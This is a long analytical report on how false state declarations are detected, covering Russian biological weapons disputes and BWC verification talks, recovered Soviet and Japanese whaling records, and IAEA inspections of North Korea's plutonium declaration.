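In 1993 the three governments began negotiating how the visits would work, but they gave up in 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who he says deliberately exhausted the talks, and Yeltsin, who had lost interest long before the end despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. The officials Yeltsin had failed to dismiss had little reason to want the talks to succeed.

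Foreign funding achieved more than the Trilateral Statement. The United States and the European Union paid to convert the former weapons sites of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to civilian work. These programmes gave outsiders regular access to the institutes and some assurance that their research and business were legitimate. The institutes needed the income. The Defence Ministry had less reason to take part, because it had its own budget and more to hide.

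As a result, foreigners could check the old programme's civilian institutes, which the Soviet Union had disguised most carefully. The military laboratories stayed closed to them, although the Soviet government had listed their locations in its first declaration in 1987.

### The American case against Russia

In April 2025 the State Department repeated its finding that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the BWC. The department believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. It uses the word "violation" only when it considers the facts and the law clear enough, and otherwise uses "compliance concern".

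The published evidence justifies suspicion but does not prove the department's conclusion, because it does not show that anyone is making weapons. The department points to expensive renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, the former virus laboratory at Zagorsk, and says the modernised buildings could support an offensive programme. They could also support a defensive one. The department adds that Russia keeps its key military sites closed and reports every year that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biological defence research. Any stronger evidence is in the classified annexes.

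The Soviet declaration of 1987 listed several Defence Ministry sites, so the department's complaint that Russia has never revealed the existence of any of these sites in its CBM declarations can be true only of declarations made since the Soviet collapse. Some of the department's wording also seems to come from older editions. The 2025 text describes the sites as still closed "nearly 30 years" after Yeltsin's decree, although 33 years had passed.

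The department's record on the subject is mixed. Its first such review, in 1984, accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological programme and of helping to produce, transfer and use toxin weapons, according to the extract in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The first accusation was right, but the second included the discredited "yellow rain" charge.

Leitenberg also worries about a remark Vladimir Putin made in 2012, shortly before returning to the presidency. Putin set the Defence Ministry 28 tasks, one of which was to develop weapons based on new physical principles, and his examples included "genetic" weapons, which the BWC would forbid. Russia has not withdrawn or explained the remark. But Putin also listed "geophysical" and "psychophysical" weapons, so the wording may reflect someone's liking for futuristic terms more than actual laboratory work.

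The United States and Russia did not discuss these issues in 2024. The United States instead imposed sanctions, including on three Russian government bodies it linked to chemical and biological weapons and on four companies that supported such bodies.

### Russia's counter-accusations

Russia's yearly declarations amount to a denial. Its government also accuses laboratories in Ukraine of using American funding to do military biological work in violation of the BWC.

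Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that on 19 June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said American documents now supported Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine. In May the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had announced an investigation into earlier American funding of 120 laboratories abroad, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. According to the Russian Defence Ministry, material her office released on 12 June indicated that American authorities had concealed information about the Ukrainian laboratories. Rtishchev said the material included a map of places where scientists had studied the microbes that cause plague, anthrax, tularaemia, Marburg fever and Ebola.

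If American officials did conceal the funding, Russia can fairly complain about a lack of openness. In April 2025 the State Department had described the United States as transparent about its laboratory support to other countries. But neither concealed funding nor the map would prove a weapons programme. Public health laboratories study anthrax and plague because people and animals catch them. Rtishchev's argument has the same weakness as the American one about Sergiyev Posad, since both rely on inferring a hostile purpose from facilities that also have a peaceful use. The American suspicion is better supported, because Russia inherited a weapons programme that its own president acknowledged.

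Moscow also has a history of false accusations about biological weapons. Leitenberg writes that from 1949 the Soviet Union accused the United States of using them all over the world, most famously in the Korean War, and that all these charges were fabricated. This does not make the present accusation false, but it is a good reason to ask for more evidence than a map.

A new dispute began in the autumn of 2026, when a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia died. The United States warned Russia that its failure to give details ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Knox (2026), in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, reported that the State Department also sent Moscow an official request for information.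 The death is no evidence of weapons work, since scientists also have to handle plague to protect people from it. But as in 1980, the United States was asking Moscow about a disease and depended on it for the answer.

### Who files the forms, and who can read them

More states now take part in the CBMs than ever before. CBW Events (2025), a service that covers BWC meetings, reported that of nearly 190 parties, 106 submitted declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, and 101 had done so by August 2025. The number has risen for about a decade. According to a United Nations briefing, the convention's secretariat introduced electronic filing in 2018, but the forms have not changed since 2011.

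These figures measure how many states file, not how many tell the truth. The State Department's findings on four countries show how little the two may have to do with each other:

| State | CBM record, according to the United States | American finding |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Files yearly; incomplete and misleading since 1992 | Violation: has an offensive programme |
| China | Has filed every year since 1989; never mentioned a past offensive programme | Concern: toxin and biotechnology research with possible weapons uses |
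| North Korea | Filed one report, in 1990, with nothing to declare | Violation: has an offensive programme |
| Iran | Since 2011 has filed only in 2016 and 2021, both times incompletely | Concern: research that could be turned to weapons |

The United States believes that China ran an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, China has filed its declarations on time for more than three decades and left out that programme every time. These accusations come from one government, and no neutral body has tested them. Getting more states to file would not fix the alleged omissions, because China and Russia already file.

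Outsiders can check only some of the declarations. The UN's website lists every state that has filed, but according to the United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions*, a declaration is public only if the state has agreed. Other parties to the treaty can read the rest, though few seem to study them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, list a shortage of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation, restricted access and doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate.

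Publishing the declarations would help most in detecting omissions, because a scientist who knows a country's laboratories might notice that one is missing from the list. But the states with the most to hide can prevent publication by withholding consent.

### The American proposal for verification by AI

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, after seven years of negotiations, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the discussions since then as largely stagnant.

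The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested that states negotiate it and write it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*. There was no plan yet for Russia to accept or refuse, so its support committed it to nothing.

No plan followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a document to explain it. When the BWC parties met in Geneva, the United States submitted no working paper but held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The first two questions on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), were what exactly AI is and how it can help to combat biological weapons.

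Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said AI could help governments collect information and fill in their CBM forms. He said it could also flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect biological incidents early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would establish that AI-assisted verification worked, the speakers avoided the question.

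Most of these uses would make declarations easier to produce but no harder to falsify. More governments might file if software filled in the forms, and software that compares forms could find contradictions between years. Neither would reveal a laboratory that a government had left out of everything it supplied.

Records of equipment purchases and DNA orders are more promising because companies hold them, and a state that left a laboratory out of its CBMs would still have to equip and supply it. But DiNanno presented supply-chain monitoring as a way for each state to carry out the convention at home, so a cheating government would be monitoring its own suppliers. The records could be used to verify compliance only if someone outside that government could see them.

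### The verification talks of 2026

The BWC parties set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a result. It failed to finish its work in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which could deal only with procedure. CBW Events (2025) noted that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke there explicitly supported the Russian position.

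The group met again in February and August 2026. Richard Guthrie attended both sessions and covered the negotiations day by day in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) and *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates agreed early that the next review conference, in 2027, should create a new open-ended group on compliance and verification. They argued mostly about what that group could discuss.

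| Question | Positions | Outcome by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must verification be legally binding? | Some states think nothing else would work; others would combine binding and voluntary measures | Still in dispute on 20 August |
| Which duties should it cover? | The United States wanted only the bans on weapons and the duty to destroy them; others wanted more, in some cases including the duty to share peaceful technology | Near agreement, after a compromise that borrowed the treaty's own words on what it prohibits |
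| How should the CBMs change? | Russia wanted states to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad; others had proposals of their own | Agreed paragraph that balances new CBMs with voluntary measures |

The dispute over scope matters because checking whether a state has weapons is a different job from checking whether rich states share vaccines and equipment with poor ones. A system that did both would need far more data, and a government annoyed about an export refusal could use it to hold up an investigation. But developing countries would get little from a system that only inspected them, and it cannot be set up without their consent.

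Russia's proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad is plainly aimed at the United States, but it is still reasonable. The existing CBMs first covered facilities on a state's own territory, and a government that wanted to hide work could fund it in another country.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. That figure overstates how close the talks are to success. Delegates accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole text, and none of it is binding unless they do. At the start of the session, several delegations refused to confirm in public what they had accepted in private, and the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent delegates home early to consider whether they wanted to negotiate seriously.

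Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August meeting, the two countries' ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums and specifically mentioned the BWC. The United States also caused delays. It questioned the words "legally-binding" and resisted several points that other delegations were ready to accept. It had proposed an AI verification system eleven months earlier, but the only working paper available when the session opened was Iran's, on prohibiting attacks on medical and biological facilities.

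The working group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026, and delegates will have five days to settle the remaining issues. If they adopt the text, the review conference can set up the new group in 2027 to begin discussing what verification might involve. Its members would then have to negotiate the rules, and again persuade Russia and the United States to agree, before any inspector could ask to see the laboratories at Sergiyev Posad.

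## How the true whale catches were recovered after 1993

In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, a biologist advising President Boris Yeltsin, told about 1,500 marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas, that the Soviet Union had run a huge illegal whale hunt starting in 1948. He published the disclosure in Nature the following year. Soviet biologists had secretly kept many of the real figures, and over the next two decades they and foreign colleagues rebuilt a nearly complete record of the Soviet catch. Two of these researchers then used the recovered data to show that Japanese fleets had also filed false reports.

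### Who kept the real records

Yablokov had hinted in private that the Soviet Union had killed far more right whales than the 15 it had officially reported killing since the war. According to KCAW's *the secret history of soviet whaling* (2014), the American biologist Robert Brownell complained to him about the lack of data on right whales, and Yablokov offered to supply more. Brownell asked if he meant five, ten or fifteen animals, and Yablokov said a few hundred.

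The Soviet state kept the true figures because it needed them for research and to run the industry. It classified even doctoral theses based on them. Science (2009) reports that biologists had to sign a KGB statement promising never to release their data.

Some Soviet biologists saved the true catch records. Dmitry Tormosov, who had worked on the fleets as a biologist and inspector, thought it an unacceptable waste to burn the "whale passports", the cards on which crews recorded each animal. He took more than 57,000 of them from his fisheries laboratory, one at a time, and hid them in his potato cellar. They covered 15 years of whaling by one Antarctic fleet, the Yuriy Dolgorukiy. Yuri Mikhalev gave copies of true records to colleagues in other laboratories and complained so loudly about the false data that he lost his research job.

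Alfred Berzin writes in his memoir that he always acted lawfully and never thought of publishing what he had promised to keep secret. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he gave Brownell a table of true catches for the North Pacific.

Much of the other evidence is gone, including most of the passports from other fleets. Scientists had also submitted papers to closed committees warning that whale stocks were in danger, but Berzin writes that officials consigned the papers to "the knife and the fire". According to the foreword to Berzin's memoir, former leading supporters of the illegal hunt, whom it does not name, also deliberately destroyed evidence because they did not want the truth to come out under Yeltsin.

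Yablokov spoke as a presidential adviser, but other parts of the Russian government opposed him. According to the editor's introduction to Yablokov's *On the Soviet Whaling Falsification, 1947-1972* (1997), he presented the figures to the IWC in 1996 despite protests from the Russian delegation, and the Foreign Ministry and the State Fisheries Committee brought charges against him for passing state secrets. Yablokov himself mentions only strong official opposition and says the work had proved dangerous.

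### Rebuilding the southern record

Between 1992 and 1996 Tormosov, Mikhalev, Berzin and a fourth biologist, Vyacheslav Zemsky, compared the secret figures with the official ones, and Brownell helped organise the work. Their report contained 256 tables and 50 maps and covered 85–90% of Soviet whaling in the Southern Hemisphere up to 1972.

Yablokov put the falsification at 82% of the reported catch. He added the 105,141 whales the fleets had left out to the 11,397 they had invented, and divided the sum by the official total. By his figures, the fleets hid a smaller share of the whales they killed, about 45%.

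Later research barely changed the totals for the species whose catches the fleets had most reason to hide. Yablokov counted 48,651 humpbacks and 3,354 southern right whales, and Ivashchenko and Clapham's 2014 table lists 48,721 and 3,368.

Japanese scientists questioned some of the new figures because they thought the fleets could not have processed so many whales in the time available. Ivashchenko and colleagues reply that Soviet crews often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest away, while Japanese crews used far more of each animal. A rough calculation supports them. The factory ship Sovetskaya Ukraina could process up to 100 humpbacks a day, and the older Slava processed 48 whales a day by its fifth season. Their fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961. At those rates, processing them would have taken about 85 days a season, well within a whaling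 voyage of seven or eight months.

### Filling the gaps in the North Pacific

Less material survived from the North Pacific. Researchers relied mainly on reports they found in a regional archive in Vladivostok. Some gave the date and position of individual catches, while others gave only totals for a month or two.

The sources sometimes contradicted one another. Ivashchenko and colleagues had three figures for the humpbacks that the Dalniy Vostok fleet took in 1963. The Soviet Union had officially reported 323, a former fleet biologist gave 226, and the fleet's production report listed 546. The factory ship had left port only in June, and its catcher boats had worked for other fleets before that, so the production report probably included whales that other ships had processed. That explains all but 84 of the difference. The fleet may have invented the rest to account for products from illegally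 caught right whales. The researchers used 226, which was consistent with how they had counted the other fleets' catches.

The researchers had no scientific reports for the Soviet land stations or for the old factory ship Aleut, and mostly accepted the official figures. This seems reasonable for the early years, when whales were plentiful near the coast and most species were legal to catch. Accepting the figures is less safe for the Aleut's last four seasons, from 1964 to 1967. A surviving journal from 1964 lists 1,662 sperm whales and 168 humpbacks, while the official figures were 1,369 and 35. The researchers guess that the ship's unreported catch was in the low hundreds. That looks low, since the journal shows 426 unreported whales of these two species in that season alone.

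For four other fleet seasons, the researchers had to estimate the number of sperm whales caught. In seasons with both true and reported figures, the average difference was 1,600 whales. They added 1,600 to the official figure for three of the four seasons and 800 for the other, which was a fleet's shortened first season, for a total of 5,600. They admit that the 800 was rather arbitrary. The known differences ranged from 454 to 3,303 whales per season, so the same method could give a total anywhere from about 1,600 to 11,600. Even the highest total would add less than 8% to the 153,686 sperm whales in their minimum count.

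The researchers also corrected a 2000 estimate by Brownell and two co-authors that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 sperm whales in the North Pacific. The earlier team had counted females twice in the totals for some years. They had also applied the under-reporting rate from two fleets to three others, at least two of which had hidden less. The 2013 paper, which Brownell also co-wrote, reduced the estimate to 159,286.

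Almost all of this evidence comes from Soviet documents and people, but it has one useful outside check. On 27 June 1967 James Mills, a passenger on a flight to Nome, Alaska, photographed a Soviet catcher boat with its harpoon line out and gray whales nearby. A US Air Force plane then found a Soviet factory ship in the area with carcasses on deck. Official Soviet positions put the nearest factory ship almost 800 miles away. The recovered records show that Soviet whalers killed 124 gray whales in the Bering Sea that year. The Air Force sighting contradicts the official positions but does not confirm that number, because the airmen could not identify the carcasses.

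### Testing Japan's reports with Soviet data

Scientists already had reason to doubt Japan's whaling figures, because true records kept by retired company staff and biologists had revealed widespread falsification at its coastal stations. In 1983 three scientists questioned the lengths that factory fleets had reported for sperm whales in the north-western Pacific, but they had no independent data to check the reports against. In 1999 Japanese members of an IWC working group stated that the factory fleets' catch numbers were correct. Yulia Ivashchenko said that people had suspected these fleets but nobody had been able to prove anything (quoted in Reed 2015, *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s*).

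The recovered Soviet data made it possible to test Japan's reported catches, because Soviet fleets had hunted the same species in the same ocean and secretly recorded what they caught. In *What's the catch?* (2015), Ivashchenko and Clapham compared the lengths of female sperm whales in the two countries' records. Few females reach 11.6 metres, the legal minimum until 1972. In the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969, Japan reported killing 1,568 females, 97.3% of them at or above the minimum. Soviet fleets killed 12,578, of which 6.6% were that long.

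Ivashchenko and Clapham then adjusted for hunting effort. For each fleet they multiplied the number of catcher boats by the number of days on which the fleet caught sperm whales. They divided the number of legal-length females by the resulting "catcher days":

| Year | Country | Females killed | At least 11.6 m | Catcher days | Legal-length females per catcher day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1968 | Japan | 584 | 573 | 1,077 | 0.53 |
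| 1968 | Soviet Union | 6,898 | 443 | 6,062 | 0.07 |
| 1969 | Japan | 984 | 952 | 1,494 | 0.64 |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | 5,680 | 381 | 5,390 | 0.07 |
| 1973 | Japan | 360 | 49 | 709 | 0.07 |
| 1973 | Soviet Union | 2,285 | 62 | 2,674 | 0.02 |
| 1974 | Japan | 461 | 47 | 630 | 0.07 |
| 1974 | Soviet Union | 2,081 | 54 | 2,884 | 0.02 |

The published ratios of the Japanese rate to the Soviet one are 7.6 for 1968 and 9.1 for 1969, but only 3.5 for both 1973 and 1974, after foreign observers had come aboard. These ratios seem to be based on rounded rates. The unrounded rates give 7.3, 9.0, 3.0 and 4.0, which does not change the conclusion.

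Ivashchenko and Clapham also compared catches in the same waters, because whales might have been larger where the Japanese hunted. On 14 days between 4 and 20 August 1969, two Japanese fleets worked an area of the eastern North Pacific where three Soviet fleets had hunted since May. The Japanese reported killing 461 females, 454 of them of legal length. The Soviet fleets had killed 2,180 females there, of which 80 were of legal length. The Slava, a Soviet fleet still in the area that August, found only eight legal-length females among 250. Its scientists wrote that the whales were widely scattered and very skittish. If the Soviet catch was typical of the whales in the area, Japanese gunners would have had to pass over almost 12,000 undersized females in two weeks to find 454 legal ones.

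A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both countries' catches had the same proportion of legal females, gave a value of 3,832.5 for the two years, far too large to be due to chance. The published calculation seems to count the legal females twice, once on their own and once among all females. Comparing legal with undersized females gives about 8,280, so the mistake understated the difference. The gap between 97% and 7% is clear even without a significance test, and the test does not explain it.

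### Could Japanese crews have chosen only large whales?

Japanese crews might have obeyed the minimum size limit and left small females alone, while Soviet crews killed whatever they found. Ivashchenko and Clapham reply that Soviet crews also looked for the largest whales, because they had to meet production targets. Soviet crews were experienced and had more boats per fleet, so they should have caught many large females if there were many.

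The change after 1972 is not conclusive on its own, because the IWC lowered the minimum length that year. The catch rate is better evidence. A large female was still worth more than a small one, yet Japanese crews reported catching only about a ninth as many large females per catcher day as in 1969. The Soviet rate also fell, by about 70%, so scarcity may explain part of the Japanese drop.

The evidence from the Southern Hemisphere is stronger. In a 2016 study, Clapham and Ivashchenko compared Japanese reports with the passports Tormosov had saved. The table shows the number of female sperm whales in each length group.

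| Length | Japan, 1960–71 | Yuriy Dolgorukiy, 1960–71 | Japan, 1972–79 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 11.1 m | 97 | 5,090 | 1,125 |
| 11.1–11.5 m | 16 | 293 | 388 |
| 11.6–12.0 m | 5,133 | 129 | 131 |
| Over 12.0 m | 553 | 24 | 21 |
| Total | 5,799 | 5,536 | 1,665 |

Before 1972, 98.1% of the females in the Japanese reports were of legal length, compared with 2.8% in the Soviet records. Clapham and Ivashchenko call it inconceivable that 88.5% of a catch could fall within a single half-metre band. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because crews that took only legal females would also have caught mostly whales just over the limit. Of the 153 legal females that the Yuriy Dolgorukiy fleet killed, 84% were in the same band.

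However, careful selection cannot explain why Japan reported so few females just under the minimum legal length. It reported 5,133 in the half-metre above the limit and 16 in the half-metre below. Gunners had to judge the length of a swimming whale by eye, and even very good ones would often have been wrong by 10 or 20 centimetres.

Clapham and Ivashchenko also rule out geography as an explanation, since both countries caught almost all their females north of 50°S. They do not think ordinary "stretching" is a sufficient explanation either. Whalers of many countries added a little to the reported length of an undersized animal they had killed by mistake, but the Japanese figures imply that crews killed undersized whales routinely and on purpose. The study did not adjust for whaling effort, but this matters little because it compares proportions of each catch.

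The two studies make a very strong case that the Japanese lengths are false, but they cannot show how many whales the fleets killed. Toshio Kasuya, a Japanese biologist who worked on factory ships, believes that the numbers and sexes were probably right and that the lengths and reproductive status were not. He says Japanese biologists were not allowed to measure whales on the ships. It is unclear how the fleets reconciled the exaggerated lengths with the amount of oil they produced. Perhaps they never did, which would explain Japan's suspiciously low oil yields in the 1960s. The lengths also do not show whether crews, companies or officials changed the figures.

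### What the corrected figures changed

To judge how far a whale population has recovered, scientists need to know its size before whaling. Nobody counted the whales then, so they work it out from later counts and the catch record, with a model such as

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + rN_t\left(1 - \frac{N_t}{K}\right) - C_t$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of whales in year $t$, $K$ the original number, $r$ the growth rate when whales are few, and $C_t$ the catch. Scientists look for a value of $K$ that leads to the number of whales alive today. If the catch record omits thousands of whales, this value will be too low, and the whales will appear closer to recovery than they are. Alternatively, scientists may trust their estimate of $K$ and wrongly conclude that the whales breed slowly or that something in the sea is harming them.

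In 1991, the geneticist Scott Baker went to study humpbacks in New Zealand's Cook Strait and found none. Humpbacks were recovering off Australia, and both populations fed in the same Antarctic waters, so he wondered if their environment had changed. According to Science, researchers found the explanation in 2009, when they assigned the true Soviet catches to particular feeding areas and saw how heavily the fleets had hunted the whales that migrated past New Zealand and the Pacific islands.

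Yablokov argued in 1997 that scientists needed to recalculate almost all their models of whale populations. Only four of the 13 supposed populations of southern right whales were known to be growing, and the secret Soviet catch was a likely reason for this. The IWC's scientists had also been too optimistic about the pygmy blue whale, a smaller kind of blue whale. They had put its numbers at over 10,000 in the mid-1960s, without knowing about Soviet catches that eventually totaled 9,215. The Soviet Union had reported ten of these.

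The sperm whale record is still incomplete. Scientists can use the Soviet passports to show that Japan reported false lengths, but not to recover the true ones. Clapham and Ivashchenko advise against using the Japanese data in population assessments, but they have nothing to replace it with.

### How the IWC and Russia responded

The IWC has accepted the recovered Soviet figures as its official record for the Southern Hemisphere and the North Pacific. In 2009 it still relied on members to report their own catches. Sidney Holt, who helped assess the Antarctic stocks in the 1960s, told Science that the Soviet data showed the need for a watertight international system of control. The Norwegian whale scientist Lars Walløe disagreed, saying that whalers now wanted meat, not oil, and had less incentive to deceive. But Soviet crews were still falsifying their catches after 1972, when their fleets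 were selling whale meat to Japan.

The editors of Berzin's memoir wrote in 2008 that Russian officials rarely discussed the matter publicly. The government held that researchers should submit any interpretation of "alternative catch data" to it for review.

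## False weapons declarations tested by inspectors: North Korea, Iraq and Syria

Soviet officials sent their false whaling and biological reports to bodies that could not check them. North Korea, Iraq and Syria gave false accounts of their weapons programmes to international inspectors, who could take samples, count equipment and ask for documents. The inspectors found contradictions in North Korea's nuclear declaration within about two months, but they needed four years to overcome Iraq's denial that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. From 2014 they doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration, but they found hidden munitions only after the government fell.

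### North Korea's 100 grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. Members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it. North Korea put off the agreement required for this for more than six years and submitted its first declaration on 4 May 1992.

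The sensitive item was plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be used as the explosive material in a bomb. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), North Korean officials told the IAEA they had separated about 100 grams in a single campaign in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. That is too little for even a crude bomb. They also mentioned a few grams from a research reactor in 1975. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, visited the unfinished building where the 1990 work had taken place, which his hosts called the Radiochemical Laboratory. He said that if it were complete, he would have no doubt that it was a reprocessing plant, a factory for extracting plutonium.

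To extract plutonium, workers dissolve used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium from the uranium and the highly radioactive waste. This leaves purified plutonium, tanks of waste that still contain a little plutonium, and smears inside the equipment. The inspectors sampled all three. They wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium, and sent the samples to laboratories in Europe and the United States.

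The smears allowed the laboratories to date the work. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, slowly turns into a different element, americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly purified plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. After $t$ years the ratio of americium atoms to the remaining plutonium-241 atoms is roughly

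$$\frac{N_{\text{Am-241}}}{N_{\text{Pu-241}}} \approx e^{\lambda t} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{14.3\ \text{years}}$$

There are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two years, and 16 after three. If North Korea had run only one campaign, in 1990, every smear should have given about the same age. The results indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

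The laboratories also looked at plutonium-240, whose share of the plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in a reactor. Its share should have been the same in the waste and the purified plutonium if both came from the same rods, but it was not. The table lists all three contradictions.

| Evidence | If the declaration were true | IAEA's finding | North Korea's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americium in the glove boxes | One campaign, in 1990 | Work in 1989, 1990 and 1991 | Nothing that explained the dates |
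| Plutonium-240 in waste and product | Same share in both | Different shares | Waste from the 1975 work had mixed with newer waste |
| Time the fuel spent in the reactor | As declared | Longer or more intense use than declared | The IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied between rods |

Some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's answers could account for a few of the mismatches. But old waste in a tank could not explain plutonium of several ages inside the glove boxes, and North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account. In a paper circulated by the UN (1995), North Korea complained that Blix had demanded further inspections on 9 February 1993, only a day after the latest team had returned to Vienna and before anyone could redo the calculations. But by then the two sides had been discussing the contradictions for months.

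### Grams or kilograms?

The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had made, because a speck and a kilogram from the same batch have the same isotope ratios. In the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix could describe the possible undeclared amount only as "grams or kilograms". If the extra plutonium came from the research reactor, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most. If workers had secretly taken more rods from the larger reactor, it could have been several kilograms. Albright, who also used information from intelligence agencies, wrote that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, or 60 to 130 times the declared amount. That would be enough for one or perhaps two bombs. He also warned that such estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be caught underestimating.

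Inspectors could have narrowed the range by measuring the waste or the reactor's fuel. North Korea prevented both.

American satellite photographs showed two probable waste sites that North Korea had not declared. At one, workers had covered the waste store with earth and landscaped the ground, with newly planted trees, according to an account published by the UN. At the other, a two-storey building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, workers had piled earth around the lower floor, turning it into a basement. Earlier photographs showed trenches between this building and the laboratory that looked suitable for pipes. IAEA officials visited the building in September 1992, but they saw only one storey and had no equipment to detect a hidden one.

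North Korea had invited the IAEA to see any site it liked, declared or not. When Blix asked to return and take samples, the minister of atomic energy replied that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit, according to the IAEA. North Korea then refused access, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. The IAEA answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. The samples put the agency in a stronger position than photographs alone would have, because North Korea could dismiss photographs as an enemy's invention.

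On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board called on North Korea to open the two sites, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect, but still kept the inspectors away from the waste sites.

The reactor's fuel offered another way to estimate the missing plutonium. North Korea claimed that almost all the fuel had been in place since the reactor started in 1986. Fuel that had replaced an earlier load would have been irradiated for less time. To test the claim, the inspectors wanted a few hundred rods from known positions, because irradiation varies across a reactor. In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the reactor without the safeguards the IAEA had requested. It worked around the clock with a faster machine that Western intelligence had not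 known about. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond, when nobody could tell where in the reactor each one had been. By 2 June the IAEA had lost the chance to select the rods it needed.

The IAEA's board suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency. The United States wanted UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, North Korea agreed to a freeze under which it would not refuel the reactor or extract plutonium from the unloaded fuel. Albright estimated that the fuel contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs. Inspectors could monitor the freeze but could not investigate past nuclear activities. The UN (1996) reported that North Korea had still not agreed on how to preserve the information needed to check its first declaration.

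The inspectors left on 31 December 2002, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003). North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. In 2009 it also acknowledged a uranium enrichment programme, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*. Enriched uranium can also be used to make a bomb, and tests on plutonium could not have revealed the programme.

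### Material accounting

Isotope analysis supplements the IAEA's basic method, material accounting, in which inspectors treat a substance much as an auditor treats money. FDD's *Perspectives on the DPRK* (2019), a briefing from a Washington think tank, puts it first among the agency's tools. The amount missing is

$$M = (S_0 + R) - (U + S_1)$$

where $S_0$ is the stock at the start, $R$ the amount received or produced, $U$ the amount used, shipped out or destroyed, and $S_1$ the stock at the end. If the state's figures are honest and complete, $M$ should be close to zero.

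The difference between the declared and measured amounts of nuclear material will rarely be exactly zero, because measurements have errors. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors could not reliably distinguish a theft of 10 kilograms, which is enough for a bomb, from ordinary error. The comparison is therefore much better at exposing large discrepancies than small ones.

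Inspectors also need independent data on at least one of the four quantities. A state that supplies all of them can choose figures that balance, much as Soviet whalers seem to have invented fin and sei whales to account for the oil of protected species. In North Korea, the inspectors had no reliable starting point because the laboratory had been operating before they arrived. Iraq had bought much of its material abroad, so the sellers also had records of it.

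### Iraq's bacterial growth medium

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its banned weapons and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect its biological, chemical and missile programmes. Iraq at first denied ever having an offensive biological programme, according to extracts from UNSCOM's reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

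Iraq's flat denial was harder to test than North Korea's declaration, which specified a year, a quantity and a batch of fuel. The inspectors first had to find something that Iraq needed to explain.

Purchasing records had already helped inspectors investigate Iraq's chemical weapons. In April 1994 a team of seven received a handwritten list of letters of credit, which are bank guarantees of payment to suppliers, for Iraqi imports. According to CBW Events, UNSCOM called the team's work a "major breakthrough".

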